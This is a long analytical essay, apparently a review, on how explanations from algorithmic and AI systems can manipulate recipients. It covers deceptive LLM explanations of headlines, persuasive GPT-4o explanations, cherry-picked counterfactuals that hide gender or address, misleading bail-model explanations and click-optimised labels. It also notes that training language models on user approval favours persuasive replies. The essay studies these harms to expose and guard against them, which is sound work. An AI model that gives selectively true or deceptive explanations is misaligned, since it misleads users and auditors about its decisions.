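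Another philosopher, Wang, had already argued that openness about the FICO score can manipulate borrowers. Wang thought that borrowers who learn that the formula rewards paying on time come to see its standards as natural and stop asking whether the system is fair, and that this exploits their vulnerability. Klenk objects that any unfairness lies in the system, not in the information about it. Exploiting a vulnerability is also not always manipulative. A manager who threatens an employee's career exploits a vulnerability, but does so openly, and many would call this coercion.

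On the indifference view, whether an explanation is manipulative depends on why the explainer chose that method of explaining, not on why it decided to explain. An organisation might publish details of its algorithm because it believes this is right. It would still manipulate people by making a video to win favour, but not by making the same video because people learn well from videos. Klenk tentatively allows for mixed motives, provided that the aim of revealing reasons actually affects what the explainer chooses. A bank that wants both to inform applicants and to earn their trust could meet this condition if it would still choose the clear explanation when a vaguer one earned more trust.

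One objection is that this definition covers too much. Suppose a lender writes to an applicant explaining exactly why it refused her, but does so only because the law requires it. On Klenk's view, the lender has manipulated her. Klenk accepts such results, holding that an explainer who reveals reasons by chance still manipulates, while one who sincerely tries and fails does not. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), he discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they are the best way to win. He thinks there is still something manipulative about this, but acknowledges that the category could become too broad when the view is applied to AI.

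The objection is strong if the goal is to protect recipients. The voters and the applicant got what they needed, and an honest but incompetent explainer would have served them worse. Klenk's definition seems better suited to judging explainers than to separating safe explanations from harmful ones. He concedes part of this in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (Klenk, 2024), where he says a manipulative explanation may inform people well and may be morally permissible.

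That paper answers a different objection, from Franke's *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024). Franke thinks that requiring explainers to improve people's decisions promotes "positive liberty", the freedom to live as one's higher self would choose. It is hard to know what anyone's higher self wants, and rulers have justified authoritarian measures by claiming to know. Klenk replies that revealing reasons means giving people information they can use, which does not require a view about what they ought to want. This seems right for most explanations of algorithms, since a regulator can require a lender to state its reasons clearly without deciding how the borrower should live.

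It is still hard to tell why an explainer chose one explanation over another. Klenk suggests comparing the chosen method with the one that someone who wanted to reveal reasons would have picked. To make that comparison, an investigator needs evidence from experiments about which explanations help people.

### Reasons with nothing in them

The photocopier experiment that Weller cites is often taken as proof that people will accept any reason at all. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) also tested larger requests, and their results were quite different:

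| What the researcher said | Small request: agreed | Large request: agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked without a reason | 60% | 24% |
| Added that they had to make copies | 93% | 24% |
| Added that they were in a rush | 94% | 42% |

The researcher had either 5 or 20 pages to copy, and the request counted as large if the other person had fewer. The empty reason made people more likely to agree to the small request but not the large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the familiar form of a request with a reason when the favour takes little effort, and pay attention to the reason itself when it takes more. The groups for the small request contained only about 15 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% amounts to 14 people agreeing instead of 9.

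This supports the suspicion that an empty reason might satisfy someone choosing a film but would not satisfy someone refused a loan. Still, the photocopier queue is a distant comparison, because the people in it were deciding whether to grant a favour, not whether to believe an explanation of a decision.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended meals with no explanation, a real explanation or a "placebic" one that conveyed no information. A placebic explanation might be that the program picked a dish because its calculations had selected it. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With 30 people divided among three groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and a meal suggestion resembles the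 small request more than the large one. Still, the result is a reason for caution about studies that judge explanations by how much users trust the system afterwards, because an explanation with no content might do well in them.

### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

Language models can produce fluent reasons for either side of a question, including the wrong one. In an online experiment published in 2025, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested how such reasons affect people's beliefs. The 589 participants each gave 20 responses. An AI system labeled news headlines as true or false. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw a generated explanation for it. When the system was deceptive, it gave the wrong label, and any explanation supported that label.

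People might follow a wrong label simply because they trust the system, so it is important to compare deceptive explanations with wrong labels alone. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, by more than a wrong label alone did. The deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. Part of that difference may reflect people's initial beliefs, since someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower her belief in it as much after an honest explanation.

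Explanations with faulty logic were less credible and did less damage, so people did respond to the quality of the reasoning to some extent, unlike those in the photocopier queue who gave way to an empty reason. But a reader who checks only the logic will not catch a false conclusion that follows validly from false premises. These explanations also made false claims about the world, which is a plainer fault than a film service citing a real Oscar that played no part in its ranking.

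### Making honest explanations more persuasive

Marusich and colleagues asked whether persuasive wording does harm when the explainer isn't trying to deceive anyone. They gave 320 people 20 short profiles each to judge. Half the participants decided whether each student would pass a course, and the other half decided whether each adult earned more than a certain amount. The language model GPT-4o had made its own prediction for every profile, and was right about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

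A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation from the same model, which the researchers had asked to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and always supported the model's prediction. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the model more often and decide less accurately, but neither prediction held. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect for persuasive explanations. The increase shrank with the extremely persuasive style, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

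Relying more on a model that is usually right should improve accuracy, unless people also follow it more often when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right in 14 cases out of 20, and a participant without explanations follows it in 12 of those and in 3 of the 6 where it is wrong. She correctly rejects its answer in the other 3, so she gets 12 + 3 = 15 cases right. With explanations, she follows it in 13 of the cases where it is right and in 4 where it is wrong, and gets 13 + 2 = 15 right. She follows the model in 17 cases instead of 15, but is no more accurate.

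The study's results showed this kind of pattern once the model's correct and incorrect predictions were analyzed separately. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more when it was right. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. The explanations were therefore persuasive but not effective, and even the neutral style was enough to persuade people.

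There were weaker signs that the persuasive styles made matters worse. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction and 31% of those given neutral explanations were more accurate than the model, compared with between 22% and 24% in the two persuasive groups, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People given the extremely persuasive explanations also took longer to answer after the text had appeared. Marusich and colleagues had not planned these analyses, so the findings need checking in a new experiment.

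The result fits earlier work on feature attributions. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that these attributions often do not improve decisions beyond what the prediction alone achieves. They also cite an experiment in which a language model turned SHAP scores into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores in 93% of cases and usually understood the model's reasoning much better, but they were no more likely to agree with its decisions. So a readable explanation can improve people's understanding of a model without making them follow it, which is some evidence against treating every convincing explanation as a sales technique.

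### Film explanations written for one viewer

Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, revisited Herlocker's question using explanations written by a language model. Their 759 American participants chose films they had seen from a list of popular titles, and GPT-4 Turbo then recommended films they hadn't seen. One group got no explanation, another got a generic one that discussed only the recommended film, and a third got a contextualised one that linked the recommended film to films the participant had watched. For *Interstellar*, a contextualised explanation mentioned *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*.

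Participants rated each recommendation on scales of 1 to 7, and their average ratings were:

| | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |
| Understanding of and trust in the recommendation | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Usefulness for deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |

The contextualised explanations raised people's interest in watching by about a quarter of a point compared with no explanation. A smaller experiment with 140 people and another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave broadly similar results.

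The generic explanations appear to have put people off, but the evidence for this is weaker. The drop in ratings from 4.61 to 4.36 was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that allowed for each person giving several ratings and for differences in age, film-watching habits and other characteristics. Tone may also have mattered. The generic explanation for *Interstellar* called the film "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", and some viewers may have disliked the joke more than the lack of personal detail.

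Compared with no explanation, the contextualised explanations increased understanding and trust the most, which the researchers measured partly by asking whether the text helped people see what the recommendation was based on. These answers show that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful. The researchers had instructed the model to highlight how each film "directly appeals to the provided viewing history", so it would have described that appeal whatever had led it to choose the film. It also had data only on which films people had watched, not on whether they had enjoyed them. Feng and colleagues warn that such explanations may attribute the wrong tastes to people, and so lose the trust the explanations had gained.

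The experiment can't show whether the contextualised explanations led to better choices. Feng and colleagues measured effectiveness by asking people whether the text helped them judge how much they would like the film, but nobody then watched it and rated it again. Readers of Bilgic and Mooney's histogram might have answered yes to the same question, although their initial ratings had almost no relation to their later opinions.

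Follow-up interviews with 30 participants suggest that some people used the explanations to choose films. One man said the films didn't interest him and that he felt he understood they weren't for him. If he was right, the explanations had been effective, though they would have scored badly on willingness to watch.

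## How true explanations can be selected to mislead

A film service that wants more people to watch a film can list every true reason for recommending it, test the reasons on customers and display the one that gets the most clicks. Weller warned that a company may have "carefully selected" even a faithful explanation to serve its own goals.

Such selection is possible because faithfulness and persuasiveness are separate properties, and an explanation can have both, either one or neither. Suppose a service recommends a film using only the ratings of people with similar tastes:

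| | Likely to persuade | Unlikely to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "People whose ratings resemble yours gave this film 4.6 stars" | "The similarity-weighted mean over 38 neighbouring accounts is 4.6" |
| Unfaithful | "We chose this film because it won an Oscar" | "We chose this film because it is 97 minutes long" |

Checking that an explanation is true therefore doesn't show that the company chose it for the viewer's benefit.

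### Three true answers to one refusal

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 650 points and refuses one who scores 630. Any of three changes alone would have raised her score to 655: a lower credit card balance, two more years of credit history, or a home in another part of the city. All three counterfactuals are true, but the refusal letter has room for only one.

| What the letter says would have changed the result | What she will probably do | Which lender it suits |
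|---|---|---|
| Paying down the card | Look for money to clear the balance | One that sells debt consolidation loans |
| Waiting two years | Wait, or apply elsewhere | One that wants to avoid questions and has nothing to sell her |
| Living elsewhere | Ask why her address counts, and perhaps complain | Neither |

A debt consolidation loan pays off existing debts with a new one. If the lender sells such loans, its advice about the card creates a customer for them. The advice may still be good, since clearing the card is the quickest of the three changes. But if she had known that waiting would also work, she might have preferred to wait because she would pay no fees.

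Where people live often correlates with their race, so a model that uses addresses can disadvantage one racial group even if race is not among its inputs. A lender that fears a discrimination complaint can mention either the card or the two years instead of the address, and either letter will be accurate.

Such a letter may not be faithful by Weller's definition, which rules out hiding important details, because the applicant would surely consider her address important. But it passes the narrower tests, because the change it describes would reverse the model's decision.

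Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, explore what would happen if companies sold advertising space beside their explanations. They name debt consolidation firms as likely advertisers beside loan refusals. In their hiring example, a rejected applicant could have got an interview by learning Python or by earning an MBA from a top business school. Python is much cheaper for her, but the employer would earn more from the MBA explanation if business schools paid more for each click.

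They also simulated a lender that favoured explanations mentioning the facts advertisers paid most for. Its estimated advertising revenue rose by 110%, from about $4.5 million to $9.4 million a year across all American credit card applications. The size of this increase depends on their assumption that four of the facts were worth ten times as much as the others. The increase also comes to less than seven cents per application, a weak motive for a lender to risk its reputation. A lender that sold its own consolidation loans could gain much more.

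### Real ratings that always look good

Selection can also mislead when nobody has picked a flattering explanation. In Bilgic and Mooney's experiment, a histogram of ratings led readers to overrate books. The ratings were real, but the program had already used them to select the books.

Suppose a service has 1,000 books and recommends the ten that a reader's neighbours rated highest. Beside each book is a chart of those ratings, mostly four and five stars. The reader may take one chart as a sign that the book is special, although the other nine charts look much the same. If each book has only a few neighbours' ratings, some books will have reached the top ten because those few people happened to be generous. To judge the book, she would need to know how often people who saw a similar chart enjoyed the book it recommended.

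### More than a hundred ways to reverse one decision

Real models usually offer far more choice than the three changes in the loan example. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a standard German credit dataset, using a common type of model and 20 facts about each person. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and the explanations varied widely.

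A rule for choosing among true explanations would limit the lender's freedom. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as giving any explanation other than the one the explainer's own rule ranks first. In the paper's example, Bob says he prefers explanations that change the fewest facts. He tells Alice, whose loan application his model rejected, that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. He doesn't mention that being male would have been enough on its own. Alice gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

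But a lender can also choose the rule for selecting an explanation after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues describe a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual changes two facts, her income and her gender. Another changes three: she earns €1,000 more, has a permanent job and is a year older. Choosing the fewest changes selects the one that mentions gender. Choosing the smallest total distance, with all the facts on a common scale, narrowly selects the other, at 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are standard, so the lender can announce whichever one conceals the role of gender.

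The rule of fewest changes would not narrow the choice for the applicant with 630 points, because each of the three counterfactuals changes one fact. Hinns and colleagues accept that breaking a tie is not cherry-picking in itself, but regard frequent ties as a sign that the rule is too loose.

An auditor would struggle to detect such choices. In one test, Hinns and colleagues claimed to follow the rule of fewest changes but secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. There were no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. The algorithm also searched partly at random, so its results varied from run to run. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the runs that avoided the sensitive facts needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones. An auditor who looked only at the quality of the explanations could therefore have preferred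 the cherry-picked ones.

### The disagreement problem

Feature attributions give the explainer a similar choice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

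Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, which make 15 pairs. On a network trained to predict COMPAS risk groups from seven facts about each defendant, ten of the pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the facts one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

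The methods sometimes agree. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 on photographs when they scored whole regions, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In about a third of the responses, people chose the one that better matched their intuition, a way of choosing that favours plausible explanations. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The participants were researchers and engineers with no apparent reason to mislead anyone, so a company that did have a reason could easily present its choice of method as normal practice.

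Methods that measure different things will give different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so a better method won't remove the need to choose. Even in the toy model in *GRANITE* (2026), where one input adds twice its value to the output, methods give different results for that input because it is correlated with another and only some methods account for the correlation.

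This is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't protect the recipient. If every method correctly answers a different question, the explainer can choose the question with the most convenient answer. Bordt and colleagues make this point when they compare four methods that disagree about one person. Checking whether methods agree is not a complete safeguard either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that methods can agree and all be wrong.

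### Choosing the comparison, the model and the length

An explainer who has settled on one method must still choose a baseline, the values with which the method compares the applicant. Suppose a lender's score gives one point for each $1,000 of income and ten points for each year in the current job. A care worker earns $40,000 and has been in her job for two years. SHAP scores each fact in a simple sum like this one by how far it falls from the average of a comparison group:

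| Comparison group | Average income | Average years in job | Points for her income | Points for her time in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other care workers | $40,000 | 5 | 0 | −30 |
| All applicants | $60,000 | 2 | −20 | 0 |

The lender can blame her time in the job or her income without changing the model or making an error. Bordt and colleagues produced the same effect with an artificial dataset of two groups. Comparing a person with everyone instead of with their own group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

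The company also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on medical data that agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations of the same prediction for each. On the German credit records, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also finds that models of different types can agree on their predictions and still receive different SHAP explanations. It would be costly for a lender to choose its model for the sake of its letters, but it could use the letters to choose between two equally accurate models.

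Finally, the explainer decides how much to say. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that explanations which highlight a few features give decision makers "unchecked power" over what people learn. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) analyses the possibility that a lender may gain by giving some applicants no advice. Saying too much can also be profitable. In the simulation by Greene and colleagues, adding an unnecessary but valuable fact to the explanations raised advertising revenue by 151%. Applicants who followed the advice with the added fact would usually still have got the loan, but would have wasted some effort.

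### Explainers and recipients with opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues argue that the freedom to choose among true explanations is harmless or even useful in cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing. An engineer debugging a model benefits from seeing 100 counterfactuals, because any of them might expose a fault. Bordt and colleagues contrast these settings with adversarial ones, such as when an applicant may want to challenge a loan refusal. The bank produces the explanation and has an interest in making its decision hard to contest.

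Bordt and colleagues hold that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an outsider can't solve the problem by demanding one. For example, nothing in the model makes the card, rather than the address, the real reason for refusing the applicant with 630 points. Tests can rule out explanations that ignore the model altogether, but they can't identify one correct explanation among the rest.

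Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can submit cases to the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. For example, she could change only the applicants' addresses and count how many decisions change. This is sound advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but it is less useful to the applicant, who can't query the model and still needs to know what to do next.

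They expect much of their criticism not to apply to models simple enough to read, though they know of no research that tests this. The loan example suggests that a readable model prevents this kind of selection only if the applicant gets to see the model. The score could come from a short table of points that anyone could follow, and the lender could still mention only the card.

The interests of banks and loan applicants are only partly opposed. A bank loses money by turning away people who would repay, so it often gains from telling them how to qualify. The bank's and the applicant's interests are likely to diverge most over facts that could support a complaint.

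### A truthful route adviser

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested how easily such explanations can lead people to worse choices. They imagined a shop owner who pays a navigation system to send drivers past the shop. Fifty people looked at maps showing several routes and their travel times. They chose a route, received a recommendation from one of four artificial advisers, and chose again. The recommended route was typically longer than the others, and no adviser gave a genuine justification for it.

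| Adviser | What it said | How often people switched | Share who would install it in their car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Long, truthful remarks about traffic signals, terrain and distance | Over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | Comparisons with worse routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the driver's good taste | 18% | 4% |

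Masters and colleagues call the exhaustive adviser "entirely truthful", but it overwhelmed people with information that had no bearing on the choice. Its explanation was factual but not faithful, because none of that information accounted for the recommendation. The contrastive adviser was more like the lender that mentions only the card, since it could accurately call its route faster than two others while ignoring a third that was faster than its own.

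Masters and colleagues also tested an adviser that made an equally self-interested recommendation but showed the routes in a table ranked by speed, with no explanation in words. People switched only 10.7% of the time. The explanations therefore seem to have added a good deal to the recommendation's effect, although the ranking may also have helped people resist it. Because nobody had to drive the slower route, people may have followed advice that they would have questioned on a real journey.

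### What law students trusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that used race and gender, among other facts, to advise judges on whether to release defendants on bail. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to use it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, each of which matched at least 97% of the model's predictions.

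| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation that included none of these four facts | 70% |
| An explanation that included past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The students' comments also showed that their answers depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of them still trusted a model that they would probably have rejected if they had seen it.

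These explanations were more misleading than the lender's letter because they reproduced the model's predictions without reporting the facts it used. Other researchers have shown that people can make explanation tools hide an input that a model uses to discriminate.

### Fair and self-serving selection

Every explanation must leave something out, so selection can't be wrong in itself. Few applicants could use a list of 100 counterfactuals, and Masters and colleagues note that people don't want complete explanations. They expect an explainer to focus on some aspects and say why one thing happened rather than another.

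Whether a selection is fair or self-serving depends on whether the recipient would choose differently after hearing what the explainer left out. Suppose the lender's letter mentions the card but not a minor factor worth half a point. Hearing about that factor would not change the applicant's plans, so the lender was right to omit it. But suppose the letter also leaves out that a different address would have got her the loan. Had she known, she might have complained instead of taking out a consolidation loan, and this omission changed her decision to the lender's advantage.

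Both parts of that finding matter. The reader who saw the flattering histogram might also choose differently if she knew that every recommended book had a similar one. The omission misled her, but it was not self-serving if the service neither noticed the problem nor gained from it. An explainer can also have good reasons to omit information that would change a choice, such as keeping fraud-detection rules from fraudsters.

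An explainer can pass the test without listing everything. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggests that several varied counterfactuals may often help a person more than the one that requires the smallest change. For the applicant with 630 points, a letter with three short lines would be enough. But a long explanation can still fail, as the exhaustive route adviser showed, because the missing fact has to be clear enough for the recipient to notice.

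Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment comes close to applying this test. Far fewer students trusted the model when its explanation also mentioned race and gender. In a small follow-up, six other participants could explore several explanations, and only one trusted the model. A lender could test its letters the same way by giving some volunteers the usual letter and others a version that adds the omitted reasons, then asking both groups what they would do next. A refused applicant can't make this comparison because she would need to know what the lender had left out.

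## Why the explainer's incentives matter: the argument and its objections

A lender that could mislead applicants with true explanations may still choose not to. The argument for expecting trouble has three premises:

1. The explainer can choose among several explanations of the same decision.
2. Its reward depends on what the recipient does next, not on how accurate the explanation is.
3. The recipient can't check the explanation.

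If all three hold, explanations will tend to drift away from what recipients need to know and towards whatever benefits the explainer most. Since this is only a tendency, one candid lender doesn't refute it. But the argument depends on all three premises. For instance, an applicant who could check her letter against the lender's model would catch a convenient omission regardless of the lender's motives.

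The first premise is secure, because researchers found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in one credit dataset. The third holds more strongly in some cases than in others. A viewer can tell whether she enjoyed a film, though not whether the service chose it for the reason it gave. A refused applicant learns less, because she never finds out what she would have done if the letter had been different. The second premise is about money, and evidence for it must come from companies.

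### What earns explainers money

Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 10 people who build recommender systems for Chinese platforms that sell meals, travel and other local services, and 20 people who use them. The platforms attach a few words to each item, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". One practitioner said that explanations help users know why they see an item, which makes them "more likely to trust the results and thus place an order". The practitioner evidently saw no conflict between informing people and selling to them, and often there may be none. But "delicious" would help sell any dish, and it doesn't explain why the system picked this one. Several users had never noticed the explanations or found them uninformative, and the constant praise led some to ignore them.

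There is less evidence of what explanations do for a platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included representatives of seven major platforms. One platform had added explanations of the form "person X also clicked Y". The benefits it reported were all changes in behaviour, with users returning more, engaging more and exploring more new content. The platform attributed these changes to the social nature of the explanation. This is one company's unpublished result, and the workshop found no strong evidence overall that explanations affect whether users return.

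Companies also have reasons to recommend an item that have nothing to do with the user's taste. Herlocker and colleagues noted in 2000 that recommenders could push high-margin items. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) describes travel sites that earn a different commission from each hotel. It also describes a ranking method, tested on Expedia data, that weighs the commission along with the hotel's relevance and price. Labeling the resulting list "recommended for you" would not tell users about the commission.

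They also show how hard this could be to notice. In a simulation, they gave each film in a MovieLens dataset an invented profit, averaging $2. They then moved the most profitable films up each viewer's list if the viewer's predicted rating for them was above 4.5 out of 5. If viewers always picked something from the list, profit per viewer rose by more than half, to over $3, with very little loss of accuracy.

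Advertising could also reward explainers. Greene and colleagues simulated a hypothetical market for advertising space beside explanations. They think that companies rarely explain their algorithms to consumers partly because they have found no way to make money from it. They propose that advertisers' bids might give people explanations they would otherwise never get, but warn that those explanations might be distorted, as they were in the simulation.

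So the evidence for the second premise is reasonable for shops and platforms, though much of it is about recommendations and little is about the text shown with them. For lenders, the evidence is mainly an inference from what they stand to lose if an applicant complains.

### A labelling rule that leaves the user with nothing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an explainer with such motives can sway even people who know about them. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, but the law makes him report whatever he finds. If he designs the investigation to maximize convictions, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she reasons perfectly and knows what he is trying to do.

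The same arithmetic applies to a shop that explains its recommendations. Suppose 30 of every 100 items suit the user, and she clicks on an item only if the chance of a good match is at least one half. Without explanations she clicks on nothing. The shop earns the same from every click, and can put the label "fits your taste" on any items it likes. The user gains 1 point by clicking on an item that suits her, loses 1 by clicking on one that doesn't, and gets 0 if she doesn't click. If the shop labels all 30 suitable items and some of the 70 others, the results per 100 items are:

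| Unsuitable items with the label | All items with the label | Chance that a labelled item suits her | Clicks | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 40 | 75% | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 50 | 60% | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 50% | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 70 | 43% | 0 | 0 |

An honest shop gets 30 clicks. The shop does best by labelling 30 of the 70 unsuitable items, or 3/7 of them:

share of items clicked = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

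chance that a labelled item suits her = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Half of her clicks now disappoint her, and her gain per item falls from 0.3 points to (0.3 × 1) − (0.3 × 1) = 0. No other rule would get the shop more clicks, because at least half of the items she clicks on must suit her, and only 30 items suit her.

When the chance is exactly one half, she is indifferent about clicking, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the explainer wants. This assumption matters little, because if the shop labelled 29 unsuitable items instead of 30, she would slightly prefer to click and the shop would still get 59 clicks.

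The label is false on unsuitable items, but the shop could get as many clicks with a true one. Suppose "shares an actor with a film you liked" is true of all the suitable films and 30 of the unsuitable ones. A service that showed this line wherever it was true would get the same 60 clicks.

The result also holds when the user's loss from a disappointing click differs from her gain from a good one. If she loses 3 points on a disappointing click and gains 1 on a good one, she clicks only when the chance of a good match is at least three quarters. The shop then labels 10 unsuitable items along with the 30 suitable ones and gets 40 clicks, and she gains 30 − (10 × 3) = 0, as before. But a shop that misjudged her and labelled 30 unsuitable items would get no clicks at all. The economist Robertson found the same in the courtroom version. Persuasion benefits the prosecutor even if the judge has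 an extreme dread of convicting the innocent, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that dread.

A stronger assumption is that the shop commits to its labelling rule. The user has to know the rule, and the shop has to stick to it after seeing which items suit her. Otherwise the shop would be tempted to label one more item, and the user, expecting this, would ignore the labels and click on nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic where the law requires it, as when prosecutors must disclose evidence, or where an organisation publishes a fixed procedure, such as a school's grading policy. Commitment is also plausible for a recommender, since one program labels millions of items in the same way and regular users can learn from experience how informative its labels are.

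Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, without commitment, an explainer facing the same rational recipient can't gain more than in their model, so 60 clicks is an upper limit. That limit doesn't hold for a user who believes every label. The shop could label all 100 items, and she would click on them all and end up 40 points worse off than if she had never seen the labels.

### Selection without intent

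A real shop can find the labelling rule that gets the most clicks by trial and error, which is easier than calculating it and doesn't require knowing how many items suit the user. It can try a slightly more generous rule on some users, keep it if clicks rise, and repeat until they stop rising. This leads the shop down the table to the row with 60 clicks, even if nobody there intends to mislead users or asks how many of the labels are wrong. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) also relaxes the assumption that the persuader knows the underlying numbers, by studying a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty.

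Companies call this kind of experiment an A/B test. Suppose a streaming service tests two true lines about a film, each on 10,000 randomly chosen viewers:

| Line shown | Clicks | Viewers glad they watched | Viewers disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A slow, quiet drama, like two you finished" | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| "Winner of an Academy Award" | 600 | 300 | 300 |

A test that counts clicks selects the line about the award, which brings 200 more clicks but leaves 20 fewer viewers glad and 220 more disappointed. The person who wrote the line may have thought it was a helpful fact, and the engineer who ran the test may never have read it. After hundreds of such tests, the surviving explanations could be highly persuasive even though nobody designed them to mislead. Developers select in a similar way when they train a language model to produce replies that users approve of.

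An investigator would find no plan to deceive in this company's emails. She would learn more by asking what the company's tests measured and how long they ran. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments that decide whether a platform launches a feature typically run for one or two weeks and measure things such as clicks and the number of items users see. Disappointment that builds up over months will not show up in such short experiments.

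Selection can also favour accuracy if the company measures something else. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already asked samples of users about individual items, for example whether a post was worth their time. In the streaming example, asking viewers afterwards whether they were glad they had watched would have favoured the quiet drama. But the wording of these surveys affects the answers, and people rarely give less than 4 out of 5.

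### Does reputation punish overselling?

The first objection to the argument is that customers who keep clicking on disappointing items will stop trusting the labels, or leave, so an explainer that wants to keep their business should explain honestly.

Abdollahpouri and colleagues accept that this limits a shop. In a second simulation, viewers could decline everything on the list. The chance that someone would buy a film fell from 10% at a predicted rating of 5 to about 2% at a rating of 4. Promoting higher-margin films still raised profit, but only down to a predicted rating of about 4.5. Below that, the shop lost more from missed sales than it gained from higher margins. Persuasive explanations could weaken this limit, though, if they kept people buying films that didn't suit them.

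Two experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe support the objection more directly. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of its usual ranking penalties for low-quality content, chiefly clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. In the other experiment, YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. If misleading explanations work like clickbait, honest ones should benefit the explainer more in the long run.

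But a test lasting one or two weeks would have led both companies to the wrong conclusion. They reached the right one because they kept a comparison group for months or years and could detect differences of half a percent. A smaller company, or one that tests only a line of text, may never detect the harm from its overselling. Participants at the workshop agreed that most changes to a ranking affect users' reported satisfaction too little for a platform to measure reliably.

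Damage to its reputation also has to cost the explainer enough to change its behaviour. Suppose the shop in the labelling example earns $1 from each click and loses 40 cents of later business for each click that disappoints. Labelling an unsuitable item still earns it 60 cents, so it labels 30 of them, as before. The shop does best by labelling only the items that suit the user once the loss exceeds $1. If only one disappointed user in five blames the label, each of those users has to cost the shop more than $5.

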